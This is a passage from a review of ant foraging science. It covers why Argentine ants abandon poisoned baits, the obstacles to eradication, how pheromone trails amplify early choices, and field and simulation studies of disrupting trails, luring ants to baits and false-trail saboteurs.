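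The hourly counts allow a rough estimate of how much abandoning the bait protects a colony. If each count represents the whole hour before it, the ants made about half as many visits to the poison in the first eight hours as they would have made at the original rate. If traffic then stayed at 20 percent of that rate, total visits over four days would be about 22 percent of what they would have been at the original rate. Abandonment can therefore cut off most of the later supply, but poison could still spread widely before most foragers stopped coming, since food reached about half of the workers in Markin's colonies within four hours.

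The researchers used a higher concentration of boric acid than recommended, partly to speed up the response. Ants might abandon a weaker bait later or less completely. But Zanola and colleagues also cite a field trial with a different poison, thiamethoxam, in which traffic had dropped by 78 percent after six hours. This suggests that the response is not limited to boric acid, although illness or death, rather than avoidance, could also explain the drop in traffic.

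### Memory and the first signs of illness

The bridge experiments did not show how the ants came to avoid the bait. Returning foragers might mark the route with a repellent "no entry" scent, which would warn nestmates that had never tasted the poison. Alternatively, the ants that had fed there might remember the place as bad.

Zanola, Czaczkes and Josens (2025), in *Toxic bait abandonment by an invasive ant is driven by aversive memories*, tested whether ants abandon poison bait because of a repellent scent or a memory of the place. They used bridges that led to sugar water, poisoned sugar water or nothing. About 80 percent of the ants abandoned the poisoned bridges within hours. The researchers then swapped the bridges' positions. A repellent scent on the wood would move with the bridge, but a memory of the place would keep ants away even from a clean bridge in the old position. The results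 supported the memory explanation, and the team found no evidence of a "no entry" scent.

Individual memory does not fully explain why so few new ants replaced those that stayed away. In their earlier paper, the researchers thought some form of communication was probably involved. The ordinary trail scent may be enough to explain it. Foragers that stop visiting the bait also stop marking the trail to it, so the trail would fade and bring in fewer recruits without any ant sending a warning. Nobody has yet shown that this happens at poisoned baits.

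The same study looked for signs that the ants felt ill. In the laboratory, ants that had drunk the poison moved 29 percent less after three hours than ants that had not. Traffic on the bridges also began to fall at about three hours. The matching times make it plausible that an ant links her illness to the place where she last fed, much as a person may avoid a food that made them sick, but they do not prove that the illness produced the memory.

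Dead ants might also put others off the bait. *Corpse-associated odours elicit avoidance in invasive ants* (2023) reports that Argentine ants avoided baits with odours they had learned to associate with corpses, although their feeding preferences did not change significantly. Corpses are unlikely to explain the bridge results, because few ants die in the first three or four hours. They could matter more later in a campaign, when many ants have died.

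If illness makes ants abandon a bait, the traditional test for a bait toxicant measures the wrong delay, because Stringer's criteria concern the time until death. Boric acid kills slowly enough to pass as a delayed poison, but if it makes foragers ill within three hours, they may stop collecting it days before it kills them. Zanola and colleagues therefore suggest that developers look for poisons that cause illness only after a delay. This agrees with Oi and Oi's results for indoxacarb, which worked well on fire ants even though it delayed only the symptoms and not the deaths.

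Pest controllers can also try to get more poison into the nest before the ants react. The 2024 paper recommends placing baits close together and giving many ants room to feed at once, so that they take as much as possible in the first two hours. After about three hours, a controller could move the bait and change its properties so that the ants treat it as a new food source. The bridge experiments did not test these proposals.

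### Why counting foragers can mislead

Pest controllers usually judge a bait by counting the ants near it. This count falls when ants die, but also when they avoid the area or stay in the nest.

In *Behavioral Effects of Low Concentrations of Boric Acid and Thiamethoxam Baits*, Im, Dar and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to ants that get too little poison to kill them quickly. Many ants in a baited colony probably get such low doses, because sharing dilutes the bait. The researchers set up 30 laboratory colonies of Argentine ants, each with about 294 workers and most with one to three queens. Each colony had a transparent nesting tube that led to a plastic cup where the ants could forage.

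Ten colonies received sugar water with 0.2 percent boric acid, ten received sugar water with 0.00005 percent thiamethoxam, and ten received plain sugar water. Each colony got a single ten-microlitre portion. The researchers photographed the tube and the cup every day for three days.

Boric acid made the ants cluster more tightly in the nest tube, and the average number in the foraging cup fell from 17.4 to 7.6. Thiamethoxam did the opposite. The number in the cup rose from 19.9 to 191.5, and by the third day about two thirds of the workers in an average colony were wandering outside the nest. The numbers hardly changed in colonies given plain sugar water.

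The researchers had chosen doses so low that most of the ants in both groups would survive the three days. A pest controller who counted only the ants outside would have wrongly concluded that boric acid had killed more than half of the colony and that thiamethoxam had made the infestation almost ten times worse.

The two reactions could also affect how much more poison the ants take in. Ants that cluster in the nest do not return to the bait, and Im and colleagues suggest that some may recover and go back to foraging. This might contribute to the recovery seen in some field trials one to four weeks after boric acid treatment. Ants that roam may drink more bait, but they may also spread the infestation to other parts of a building. The experiment was too short to show whether either happens.

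Three days after treatment, single ants from the boric acid colonies walked as far in a ten-minute test as untreated ants. Zanola's team found a 29 percent drop in movement, but their ants had drunk a solution about 15 times as strong and were tested after only three hours. Ants with a small dose may stay in the nest for reasons other than difficulty walking. Im and colleagues think they may be trying to conserve water, since boric acid damages the organs that regulate it.

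Clustering may also explain part of the decline on the poisoned bridge. Ants that fed there may have stayed home because they were ill, while others kept the sugar bridge busy. The swaps in the 2025 study are good evidence that the ants also learned to avoid the place, but illness could have contributed too. To find out how many ants a bait has killed, researchers would need to open nests, look for living queens and brood, and keep watching long enough to see whether foragers return.

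### Defences against disease

Ants faced contagious disease long before anyone gave them poison baits. They disinfect pupae that carry fungal spores and destroy those with serious infections. They also avoid moving into nests that contain corpses. Biologists call these collective defences social immunity.

A 2018 study by Stroeymeyt and colleagues, cited by Zanola and colleagues, found that ants respond to a pathogen by changing their network of contacts in a way that isolates foragers from the queens. Foragers are the most likely to bring a disease home, and losing the queens would harm the colony most.

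A similar change could slow a poison. Suppose the food now has to pass through two more workers before it reaches a queen, and each transfer halves the concentration, as in the earlier example. She would receive a quarter of the concentration she would otherwise get. For a toxicant with a tenfold usable range, that reduction could easily make a harmful dose harmless.

But the colony would have to react in time. Ants can detect some pathogens before an infection has spread, but they may not notice a palatable poison until those that drank it fall ill. By then, much of it may already be in other ants' crops. The queens also have to eat, so workers cannot cut them off from incoming food for long. It is unclear whether a poison in food triggers the change, and even if it does, the change might only delay the poison.

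Some of a colony's defences against disease could make a contact poison such as fipronil spread further. Grooming removes spores, and carrying corpses to a refuse pile keeps infection away from the brood, but both behaviours also pass fipronil from ant to ant.

### Many queens, separate nests and reinvasion

A bait could fail because of how the population is organised, even if the ants never stopped eating it. Hoffmann and colleagues list three conditions for any eradication: the method must be able to reach every individual, it must kill them faster than they can multiply, and no new ones may arrive from outside.

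Many queens make the first condition harder to meet, because a bait that almost always kills a single queen can often fail to kill a whole population. If a bait has a 99 percent chance of killing each queen, independently of the others, the chance that it kills all of 50 queens is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. For 200 queens, it is about 13 percent. The real odds will differ because queens in one nest depend on the same workers, so they are likely to live or die together.

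Killing the queens may not be enough either. In some species, their loss causes brood to develop into new queens and males. Pupae do not eat, so those already developing into queens can survive a bait treatment and emerge afterwards to restart the colony.

But the number of queens cannot be the whole explanation. Bigheaded ants also live in dense populations with many queens, yet a single treatment seems able to eradicate them, while Argentine ants and fire ants need several. Hoffmann and colleagues found no obvious feature of the ants' biology that would predict the difference.

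Separate nests also make a colony harder to poison. Shared food travels only tens of metres, so one bait station cannot poison a whole Argentine ant supercolony, and a campaign has to place bait within reach of every nest. Even some of Buczkowski's carpenter ant colonies, which occupied just two trees, stayed active in the second tree after baiting.

*Using spatially explicit surveillance models to provide confidence in the eradication* reports that surviving Argentine ant nests may occupy only a few metres of ground, and that teams spend much of their time and money finding the last 1 percent of the ants. If teams stop searching too early, the population can grow back. *Declaration of local chemical eradication of the Argentine ant* calls the decision to stop monitoring the most important factor in whether an eradication succeeds.

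Tolerance between nests can also help ants survive treatment. American City & County's *Cities find a weapon in the fire ant fight* reports that fire ant colonies with many queens tend to take in survivors from disrupted mounds nearby, whereas colonies with one queen attack outsiders. If a treatment destroys one mound but misses the next, some workers may therefore survive by joining the neighboring colony.

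Cleared land does not stay clear unless something keeps new ants out. Queens of some species can fly many kilometres, and ants also travel in vehicles and in goods such as soil. At the Port of Brisbane, the programme eradicated every colony it could find and officials declared the land free of fire ants, but ants from the larger population have since moved back into part of it.

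## How a pheromone trail amplifies early choices

A scent trail can get stronger with use, unlike a poison in shared food, which usually gets weaker as ants pass it on. Each ant that follows the trail may add scent for the next, so a few early choices, made more or less at random, can commit most of a colony's foragers to one path. Someone manipulating the trail may need very little scent to influence those first choices.

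### Laying, following and evaporation

When a path splits into two equal branches that rejoin just before some food, the first ants find no scent on either branch, so they choose at random. If four of the first six go left and all six mark the ground as they walk, the left branch now has twice as much scent as the right. The seventh ant is then somewhat more likely to go left, and if she does, she widens the gap. Scent evaporates from both branches, but ants replace it faster on the busier one.

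In some species, this loop can start without any food. Aron and Pasteels watched Argentine ants cross a narrow cardboard bridge 15 centimetres long and found that the ants marked it in both directions, though more on the way back to the nest. When a colony enters new ground, its workers first wander at random near the nest. As they move further out, a trail forms between the explored area and the nest. This trail has no fixed destination, so the ants can build up a busy route before any of them has found food.

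### The choice rule

Ants do not follow a trail automatically. A stronger scent only makes it more likely that they will. Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his colleagues in Belgium expressed this as a rule for an ant that reaches a fork with branches A and B:

P(A) = (k + A)ⁿ / ((k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ)

P(A) is the probability that the ant takes branch A. *A* and *B* are the numbers of ants that have already used each branch, which serve as a measure of its scent. The constant *k* is the attraction of an unmarked branch, so when *k* is high, many ants must pass before their scent makes much difference. The exponent *n* sets how sharply ants respond to a difference between the branches. *A new approach in understanding pheromone based collective behavior of ants* (von Thienen, 2016), a doctoral thesis that tested the rule, reports that the original simulations used *n* = 2 and *k* = 20.

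Suppose 30 ants have taken branch A and 20 have taken branch B. With *k* = 20 and an exponent of 2, the probability that the next ant takes A is 50² / (50² + 40²), or 61 percent. After 300 ants have taken A and 200 have taken B, it is 320² / (320² + 220²), or 68 percent. The ratio between the branches is the same, but the busier branch attracts a larger share of new ants because *k* is now small relative to the counts.

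| Past traffic on A and B | A's share of past traffic | Chance that the next ant takes A |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 60% | 52% |
| 30 and 20 | 60% | 61% |
| 300 and 200 | 60% | 68% |
| 3,000 and 2,000 | 60% | 69% |

In the first row, the next ant's probability of taking A is lower than A's share of past traffic, so that share tends to shrink, while in the other rows it tends to grow. With these values, a small lead begins to grow as a share of traffic once about 40 ants have crossed in total.

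One branch can take over only if the exponent *n* is greater than 1. If *n* were 1, traffic of 300 against 200 would give the busier branch a 59 percent chance of attracting the next ant. That is slightly less than its 60 percent share of the traffic, so the lead would never reinforce itself and the ants would keep using both branches.

The rule also implies that anyone trying to redirect a colony will have more effect early on. If scent equal to ten ants' marks is added to one branch of an unmarked fork, the next ant has a 69 percent chance of taking that branch. If 300 ants have already used each branch, the same amount of scent raises the chance only from 50 to 51.5 percent.

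The formula leaves out evaporation, so an ant that passed an hour ago counts the same as one that passed a minute ago. In reality, scent fades, and researchers have estimated that a black garden ant's mark lasts 47 minutes on average. If a mark lasts about that long, say 40 minutes, and one ant a minute reaches the fork, the two branches together settle at about 40 ants' worth of scent, the level at which a small lead starts to grow. With less traffic, the ants would tend to keep using both branches.

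In *Phase transition between disordered and ordered foraging in Pharaoh's ants*, Beekman, Sumpter and Ratnieks found that small colonies of Pharaoh's ants forage in a disorganised way and that only larger colonies forage along trails. A small colony may have too few foragers to replace a trail's scent as fast as it evaporates.

### How far to trust the numbers

Deneubourg's group chose the values of *n* and *k* to match the behavior of whole colonies, but even then the simulations did not fit the experiments closely. Von Thienen measured how strongly ants of three species, including the Argentine ant, respond to different concentrations of trail scent. With realistic values from such measurements, the original model no longer explained the Argentine ant experiments it was built to explain.

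The measurements also agreed with Weber's law, under which an animal's ability to tell two stimuli apart depends on the ratio between them and, within limits, not on how strong they are. If that holds for trail scent, ants should choose the stronger trail about as often at 300 against 200 as at 30 against 20, provided they can easily detect the scent in both cases. The rise from 61 to 68 percent would then apply only to faint trails, if at all. The formula comes close to Weber's law on strong trails, where *k* hardly matters and the probability levels off at 69 percent.

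Von Thienen kept the idea of amplification. A version of the model that included the measured responses reproduced both the general pattern and the numbers seen in the experiments. The worked figures are therefore best read as an illustration of how a lead grows, with the evidence that it does grow coming from the experiments on ants.

### Bridges with two branches

Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989) reported the best-known test in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*. They connected a nest to food with a bridge that split into two branches. When the branches were equally long, more than 80 percent of the ants ended up on the same branch in 23 of 26 trials, 10 times on one branch and 13 times on the other.

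If each ant had chosen by tossing a coin, several hundred ants would almost never have split as unevenly as 80 to 20, so the ants were clearly influencing each other. But the two branches won about equally often, so neither had much of an initial advantage, and small chance differences among the first ants probably decided most trials.

When one branch was twice as long as the other, more than 80 percent of the ants took the short one in 13 of 14 trials. The long branch never reached that level. This can happen without any ant comparing the two lengths. The first ants leave the nest and split about evenly, but those on the short branch reach the food sooner. When they turn back, the far end of the long branch has no scent yet because the ants on it have not arrived. Most of the returning ants therefore choose the short branch and mark it again. By the time the other ants reach the food, the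 short branch already has more scent.

The colony finds a shortcut by the same process that makes it settle on one of two identical branches. The process amplifies any early lead, and the shorter branch gets ahead because ants complete it sooner. It would amplify an irrelevant difference just as readily. For example, ants tend to walk along walls, and a trail can reinforce that preference if a wall runs beside one branch.

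### Two-way traffic in army ant raids

A laboratory bridge usually leads to a single food source, whereas army ants raid ground where prey is scattered. Franks, Gomez, Goss and colleagues (1991) tested in the field whether an *Eciton burchellii* raid could organise itself through interactions among the foragers, without central control (*The blind leading the blind in army ant raid patterns*). They found evidence that outgoing and returning ants influence each other through the scent they both lay, and that this gives the raid its structure.

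Outbound ants respond partly to scent that returning ants have just laid. The amount of returning traffic depends on where the raid has caught prey, so the trail carries some information about where prey is. A branch may therefore win because it leads to more food. In the equal-bridge trials, both branches led to the same food, and the winner was close to arbitrary.

Franks and colleagues also changed the distribution of prey in front of *Eciton burchellii* swarms, which made the ants raid in a pattern more typical of other army ant species. This is good evidence that the location of prey shapes a raid, because the researchers controlled what the ants found. The team had ants walk in circles to measure how scent strength affects their speed.

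### Staying with poorer food

When two food sources of different quality appear at the same time, ants can usually concentrate on the better one. Foragers lay more scent after feeding on richer food, so the trail to it becomes stronger. If the poorer source appears first, the ants may fail to concentrate on the better one.

Under Deneubourg's rule, a new trail competes poorly with an established one, even when the new trail leads to better food. Suppose 300 ants have marked the branch to a weak sugar solution and none have marked the branch to a stronger one. The chance that the next ant takes the unmarked branch is 20² / (20² + 320²), or about 1 in 257. If ten ants then find the stronger solution and each lays three times the usual amount of scent, the chance rises only to about 1 in 42.

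In *Mass recruitment*, Beckers describes testing this in 1987 with colonies of five species. Once each colony was recruiting to a sugar solution, the researchers introduced another ten times as concentrated. Black garden ants and Argentine ants, which rely on trails to recruit large numbers of foragers, could not shift them to the richer solution. *Tetramorium caespitum* and *Myrmica sabuleti* adjusted quickly.

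The two flexible species also use group recruitment, in which a returning ant leads several nestmates to the food. This probably explains the difference. A leader can take a group to the new source before its trail is strong enough to compete, and those ants can then reinforce the trail on the way home.

Group recruitment does not always free a colony from its first choice. In experiments reported in 1991, de Biseau, Deneubourg and Pasteels found that *Myrmica sabuleti* colonies quickly abandoned a weak solution for one ten times as strong, as Beckers had reported, but stayed with the first solution when the second was only twice as strong. Argentine ants can apparently remain stuck even when the second option is much better.

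Laboratory conditions may cause some of this inflexibility. *Negative feedback enables fast and flexible collective decision-making in ants* found that crowding at feeding sites allowed black garden ant colonies to switch to better food even while they were recruiting strongly, and a computer simulation gave the same result. This was one of the species that had failed to switch in Beckers's experiments. A feeder with room for every visitor prevents the crowding that colonies may often meet outdoors, where a droplet of honeydew can hold only a few ants.

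Individual ants also seem to avoid crowds. In *Negative feedback*, an experiment on the same species, researchers trained ants to visit two equally good food sources with different odours. Each ant fed alone at one source and, at the other, beside nestmates or glass beads coated with chemicals from ants' bodies. The ants tended to avoid the occupied source and laid less scent on the way to it. As a source gets crowded, its trail can therefore stop growing while there is still food left.

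### How ants leave an established trail

A colony can discover better food only if some ants leave the trail. In the example above, 1 ant in 257 would do so. Real ants may do so more often, because some miss or ignore even a strong scent. If 5 percent of ants chose a branch at random and the rest followed the rule, about 1 in 35 would take the unmarked branch. Such errors waste some foraging time, but von Thienen suggests they help keep the colony flexible.

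U-turns have a similar effect, since an ant that turns back can try the other branch. In *Path selection and foraging efficiency in Argentine ant transport networks*, Garnier, Guérécheau and colleagues found that ants preferred whichever branch required the smaller change of direction, and were more likely to go back after a sharper turn. The shape of a fork can therefore push the first ants toward one branch before there is any scent to follow, and can make some of them turn back afterwards.

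Evaporation weakens old choices only if ants stop renewing them. Suppose 300 ants have marked one branch and 200 the other. If both branches lose nine tenths of their scent, what remains is equivalent to the marks of 30 ants and 20 ants. Under Deneubourg's rule, the chance that the next ant takes the stronger branch then falls from 68 to 61 percent. But ants keep marking the way to a poorer source while they are still collecting food there, so a fast-fading scent is most useful once that source has run out.

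Experienced foragers can also ignore a trail because of what they remember. Von Thienen found that memory changed both how much scent ants needed before they responded and how often they made mistakes in following a trail. Memory can keep ants away from a bad place, as it did at the poisoned bridges in Buenos Aires. But it can also keep a colony feeding at the poorer source, because ants that have fed there successfully many times may keep going back after the trail has faded.

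Pharaoh's ants have a more direct way to close a path. According to Science News' *Unway Sign*, Elva Robinson and her colleagues reported in 2005 that these ants mark unrewarding paths with a repellent. The team had not identified the chemical, so their evidence was the ants' behaviour, with some zigzagging or making U-turns as they approached the mark. Nigel Franks and his colleagues had modelled a hypothetical repellent in the 1990s and found that it made trail systems far more efficient, but reviewers were scathing about the idea.

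In a follow-up, *Decay rates of attractive and repellent pheromones in an ant foraging trail*, Robinson, Green and Jenner (2008) measured how long such marks affected ants at a fork. The repellent worked for 78 minutes and a short-lived attractive scent for 33. A repellent mark can therefore keep turning ants away after the attractive scent laid at the same time has stopped working. But Pharaoh's ants also lay a long-lasting attractive scent, so a blocked path may become attractive again once the repellent fades.

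Computer simulations suggest that a repellent could help ants abandon a trail that no longer leads to food. In one set, food moved from one branch of a fork to the other after ten minutes. The simulated ants found the food again if they could lay a repellent, but with only an attractive scent they kept visiting the empty branch. Real ants usually stop marking the path to an exhausted source, so they may abandon an old trail more easily than the simulated ones. Argentine ants may have to do this without a repellent, since they showed no sign of using one at poisoned baits.

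## How trails are disrupted, baited and falsified

People can disrupt an ant trail with the chemical the ants use to mark it. A lot of it in the air makes the trail hard to follow, a little next to a poison draws ants in, and a line of it in the wrong place could lead them away from food. Researchers have tried the first two methods outdoors on Argentine ants. The main evidence that false trails could starve a whole colony is a computer simulation.

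### Flooding an area with scent

Most of these trials used (Z)-9-hexadecenal, a chemical that Argentine ants carry in their bodies and follow when it is drawn in a line. Several moth species use it in their sex pheromones, so chemical companies already sell it. Fruit growers release moth pheromones in orchards to stop males from finding females, and researchers adapted the method to ants.

An ant stays on a trail by sensing how the scent changes to her left and right, as Stringer, Corn and colleagues (2017) explain in *Thigmotaxis Mediates Trail Odour Disruption*. When a much stronger source is nearby, the scent no longer drops noticeably at the trail's edges, so she cannot tell when she is leaving it.

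In experiments published in 2008, David Suckling's team put a source of the pheromone beside Argentine ant trails and filmed the result. Most ants had been walking along the same line, but within seconds of the treatment they were straying from the trail in many directions. They did not flee, and the number of ants near the source rose, apparently because new ones arrived faster than others left. Outdoors, the team scattered scented, wax-coated sand over plots of one and four square metres. Fewer ants came to baits there, but the effect lasted only a day or two because the sand lost half of its pheromone every 30 hours.

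The team then switched to microcapsules, which release the scent more slowly. In *Trail Pheromone Disruption of Argentine Ant Trail Formation and Foraging* (2010), Suckling, Peck and colleagues sprayed the capsules on four 400-square-metre plots in Hawai'i Volcanoes National Park and left four similar plots unsprayed. For five weeks they tested the plots with cards baited with tuna and corn syrup. On each visit they put two cards in each plot where ants had already built trails, and three at new, randomly chosen spots.

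Trails to the cards were less common in the sprayed plots for up to 14 days. The number of ants on the randomly placed cards also fell, but the effect on trails lasted longer. Spraying made less difference at the familiar spots, and the team suggests that the ants had used other cues, such as the smell of the food, to learn where those baits were. Flooding may therefore be better at stopping a colony from exploiting new food than food it already knows.

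The dose was 15 grams of the chemical per plot. Choe, Villafuerte and Tsutsui (2012), in *Trail Pheromone of the Argentine Ant*, measured about 13 nanograms per worker in one Californian population and 23 in another. At the higher figure, 15 grams is as much as 640 million workers carry.

The treated area also has to be large. When Suckling and colleagues sprayed only squares of paper about 21 centimetres wide, with bait in the middle, the number of ants on the bait did not fall significantly. The ants probably formed trails nearby and then found the food one by one.

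Suckling, Stringer and Corn (2011), in *Argentine ant trail pheromone disruption is mediated by trail concentration*, measured how much pheromone it takes to hide a trail. They drew a 30-centimetre main trail of pheromone on glass and a shorter line 1.5 centimetres upwind of it. The upwind line had to be 100 times as strong as the main trail to disrupt it, whether the main trail was weak (1 picogram, or a trillionth of a gram, per centimetre) or strong (100 picograms per centimetre).

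We would expect a constant ratio if ants compare scents by proportion, as von Thienen's measurements suggested. A constant ratio means the busiest trails are the hardest to hide. Suckling, Stringer and Corn expect flooding to work best on new or weak trails, such as those at the edge of an invasion.

Physical guides can help ants slightly when a trail is disrupted. Argentine ants often walk along edges, so Stringer and colleagues laid a cotton thread over a scent line and flooded it with scent from upwind. They measured how closely the ants kept to a straight line, with 1 as a perfect score. Under the strongest flood, the ants scored about 0.5 with the thread and 0.3 without it. The thread's overall effect was not statistically significant, and it did not increase the number of ants that reached the food. Outdoors, wind may be a bigger obstacle to disrupting trails, because ants can follow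 a trail again soon after they return to clean air.

### Fewer trails, but as many ants

Flooding an area with trail pheromone might shrink a colony if it kept ants from recruiting nestmates to food for long enough. Nishisue, Sunamura and colleagues (2010) tested this for two years in house gardens in urban Japan, in *Long-Term Field Trial to Control the Invasive Argentine Ant*. From April to November they kept dispensers of (Z)-9-hexadecenal in plots of 100 square metres, replaced them every month, and checked monthly how many ants came to baits. Foraging stayed low throughout. In the review *Alternative Methods of Ant (Hymenoptera: Formicidae) Control*, Suiter, Gochnour and colleagues (2021) put the reduction at 70 percent over a season.

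Nishisue's team temporarily removed the dispensers to check whether the ants had died or just could not find the baits. Foraging in the treated plots was then no different from that in the untreated plots, so the treatment had apparently not reduced the number of ants.

Suiter and colleagues think ants probably moved in from untreated land. A garden plot is also a tiny part of a supercolony, and its ants can get food from outside. Nishisue and colleagues think the population might decline if the treatment covered a significant part of the colony or used a more potent product. In a follow-up trial described by Suiter and colleagues, ant numbers fell only when the researchers also put out a toxic bait, so enough ants evidently still found the bait for it to work.

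Flooding might also hurt a colony by letting its rivals take more of the food. In *Disruption of Foraging by a Dominant Invasive Species*, Westermann, Suckling and Lester (2014) put 50 crumbs of marzipan on each card in a New Zealand town where Argentine ants compete with other species. The native ant *Monomorium antarcticum* took an average of 4.6 crumbs per card without the pheromone and 28 of the 50 at the highest dose.

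Two other species also gained, one rising from 4 crumbs to 20 and the other from 1.6 to 6.7. Argentine ants also became less aggressive, attacking the smallest competitor, *Ochetellus glaber*, in 18 of 29 recorded encounters without the pheromone and in 12 of 35 at the highest dose. But each card was out for only about an hour and a half, so the experiment could not show whether losing food this way makes a colony smaller.

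There is less field evidence for other species. *Pheromone-Mediated Social Organization and Pest Management of the Red Imported Fire Ant*, a review published in January 2026, reports that in the laboratory, an excess of one of the fire ant's own trail chemicals made workers slower to find food, and fewer of them brought it back to the nest. It adds that nobody has systematically evaluated the method under complex field conditions, and that the pheromone's cost and stability limit its use.

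### A scent missing from the trail

One reason flooding only partly works may be that it uses the wrong chemical. Researchers had long treated (Z)-9-hexadecenal as the Argentine ant's main trail pheromone because the ants carry it in their bodies and follow it. To look for it on the trail itself, Choe and colleagues let ants walk across coated wire to food or a new nest, then washed the wire and analysed what came off.

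They found two other chemicals, dolichodial and iridomyrmecin, but could not detect any (Z)-9-hexadecenal, even on a trail 3.5 metres long. The trail therefore held at most about 0.3 picograms of it per centimetre.

Even a trace of (Z)-9-hexadecenal might matter, though. Choe's team drew S-shaped lines on paper and counted the ants that followed a whole line within two minutes. On average, 2.1 ants followed a mixture of dolichodial and iridomyrmecin, 0.2 followed a trace of (Z)-9-hexadecenal alone, and 5 followed a line containing all three. The trace in this test was 0.7 picograms per centimetre, which seems to be more than a natural trail holds, but in a separate choice test even 0.2 picograms made very faint trails attractive.

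Hiding a trail under more of the same scent therefore does not fully explain how flooding works. The flood may instead distract ants with a scent they find very attractive, while the trail's main chemicals remain detectable. Choe and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some ants kept following their trails in the field trials. An excess of those main chemicals, dolichodial and iridomyrmecin, might work better, but according to Stringer and colleagues they were not commercially available as of 2017.

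### Luring ants to a poison

Small amounts of the pheromone (Z)-9-hexadecenal can bring ants to a bait. In 2000, Greenberg and Klotz offered Argentine ants vials of sugar solution to drink through holes in a plastic membrane, and some of the membranes carried the pheromone. Suiter and colleagues report that ants in the field drank 29 percent more from the vials with the pheromone in the first four hours and 33 percent more over 24 hours. In the laboratory, the pheromone increased feeding by more than 150 percent.

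Extra feeding in the first few hours would be especially valuable with a poisoned bait, because the ants in Buenos Aires began to abandon boric acid after about three hours. But Greenberg and Klotz used plain sugar solution, so their experiment does not show whether the scent would also keep ants coming back to a bait that had made them ill.

The scent may increase feeding both by attracting more ants and by making each ant less selective. In *Trail pheromone modulates subjective reward evaluation in Argentine ants* (2020), Rossi, Pereyra and colleagues exposed ants to (Z)-9-hexadecenal before offering them sugar solutions of different strengths. The exposed ants accepted the solutions more readily, but the scent did not affect how well they learned to associate an odour with sugar or remembered the association. It may therefore also do little to stop ants from learning that a bait is bad,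 though Rossi's team tested only rewards.

Welzel and Choe added the pheromone to a commercial gel bait containing thiamethoxam, one of the slow poisons that Rust and his colleagues had tested. In the laboratory, more than twice as many ants fed on the scented gel as on the ordinary gel, and significantly more had died after a week. At ten infested homes, ants ate two to three times as much of the scented gel. Suiter and colleagues report that after four weeks, ant activity had fallen by 74 percent with the scented gel and by 42 percent with the ordinary gel.

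For ethical reasons, the researchers left no infested home untreated, so part of each decline might have happened without any bait. The difference in decline between the two gels is better evidence that the lure helped, although ten homes is a small sample.

Adding a pheromone lure can also make an insecticide spray more effective. In the trade magazine PCT in 2014, Choe and Campbell described spraying a circle 25 centimetres wide in boxes that each held an average of 731 ants. The circle was on the opposite side of the box from the nest and food. Within a week, an average of 291 ants died when the spray contained only fipronil, and 458 died when it also contained pheromone. Only 66 died with pheromone alone, so the pheromone probably increased deaths by drawing more ants to the fipronil.

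At houses in Riverside, California, fipronil with pheromone reduced ant foraging by 84 to 98 percent two weeks after treatment, compared with 48 to 86 percent for fipronil alone. After eight weeks, the average reductions were 42 percent with pheromone and 17 percent without it, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The laboratory spray contained two micrograms of pheromone per millilitre. If the circle received a single three-millilitre squirt, the plots in Hawai'i had about 300 times as much pheromone per square metre as the circle. An attacker who wants to lure ants therefore needs far less scent than one who wants to hide their trails, and can leave the colony's trails and food sharing intact. The lure brings more ants to the poison, which must still act slowly enough for them to share it.

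### Stolen trails and false alarms

Any animal that can detect a trail pheromone may be able to follow it to food that another animal has found. Adams described this in tropical turtle ants of the genus *Cephalotes*, which follow the trails of *Azteca* ants to their food. Unlike a pest controller, the turtle ants do not need to change the trail.

The habit extends beyond these two groups. *Extensive Field Observations Throw Light on the Evolution of Mimicry*, a field study published in December 2025, recorded nine species of *Camponotus* and *Colobopsis* following the trails of *Crematogaster* ants. The habit was common in some species, including *Camponotus lateralis*, and rare in others. *Camponotus* ants seem to perceive *Crematogaster* trail chemicals easily, so they may not have needed a new sense to follow the trails.

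In *Ants Sense, and Follow, Trail Pheromones of Ant Community Members*, Chalissery, Renyard and colleagues (2019) studied the same ability in black garden ants, European fire ants and Western carpenter ants, which live alongside each other. They exposed the ants' antennae to a synthetic blend of trail pheromones from six species and measured the electrical response. As the title indicates, they concluded that ants can detect and follow the trails of other species in their community.

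A thief of this kind exploits information without falsifying it, but some slave-making ants send a false signal. When raiding another colony, they release a chemical that the defenders treat as their own alarm pheromone. The defenders panic and scatter, and the raiders carry off pupae that will grow up to work for them. The attack uses alarm rather than a trail, but it shows that outsiders can use a colony's own chemical signals to disable its defence.

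### A simulated colony with saboteurs

In *Hacking the Colony* (2022), Aswale, López and colleagues simulated a colony of 1,024 ants in which a few lay false trails. The simulation had one nest and one food source, and each run lasted 50,000 steps. The researchers were mainly interested in robots that coordinate by leaving marks for each other, as ants do.

The simulated ants lay two scents. An ant looking for food lays "home" scent, and an ant carrying food back lays "food" scent. Her marks get weaker the longer she has walked since leaving the nest or the food, so food scent is strongest near the food. An ant looking for food samples up to 32 random points around her and turns toward the one with the most food scent. Repeating this normally leads her to the food.

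The saboteurs reverse this pattern. They start in the nest, facing the food source, and after 100 steps begin to lay food scent although they have found no food. The honest ants cannot tell the false scent from the real one, or a saboteur from a nestmate. In the first version, the saboteurs' scent weakened as they walked, and the attack failed after about 10,000 steps. The researchers then let each saboteur's scent return to full strength whenever she crossed the nest.

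Because saboteurs also follow food scent, they gathered around the nest and kept strengthening each other's marks. This made the food scent strongest at the nest, so most honest ants that went looking for food were trapped nearby.

In a colony without saboteurs, each ant collected an average of 21.74 loads of food. With 32 saboteurs, about 3 percent of the colony, honest ants averaged 0.14 loads. Only 13 percent of the honest ants delivered any food, nearly all of them in the first fifth of the run. Most of these ants were trapped when they returned to the nest.

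The damage depended on the number of saboteurs and how long their false scent lasted. When the scent never evaporated, four saboteurs were enough to cut food collection to 5 percent of normal. Saboteurs had to make up a much larger share of the colony for the attack to work if the false scent evaporated more than about five times as fast as real scent.

The ants that found food had little trouble getting home, because they followed the home scent, which the saboteurs left alone. Attacking both scents might have done more harm.

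### A warning scent and its limits

As a defence, Aswale and colleagues gave the honest ants a third scent to use as a warning. An ant that follows food scent without finding food gradually loses patience and lays more and more of the warning scent. Finding food restores her patience at once, and she also regains it when there is no food scent around her. Other honest ants ignore the food scent wherever the warning scent is stronger.

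| Saboteurs | How fast the false scent evaporates | Loads per honest ant without warnings | Loads with warnings, at good settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (3%) | Same as real scent | 0.14 | just over 8 |
| 128 (12.5%) | Five times as fast | 0.12 | almost 8 |
| 512 (50%) | Never | 0.02 | 0.35 |

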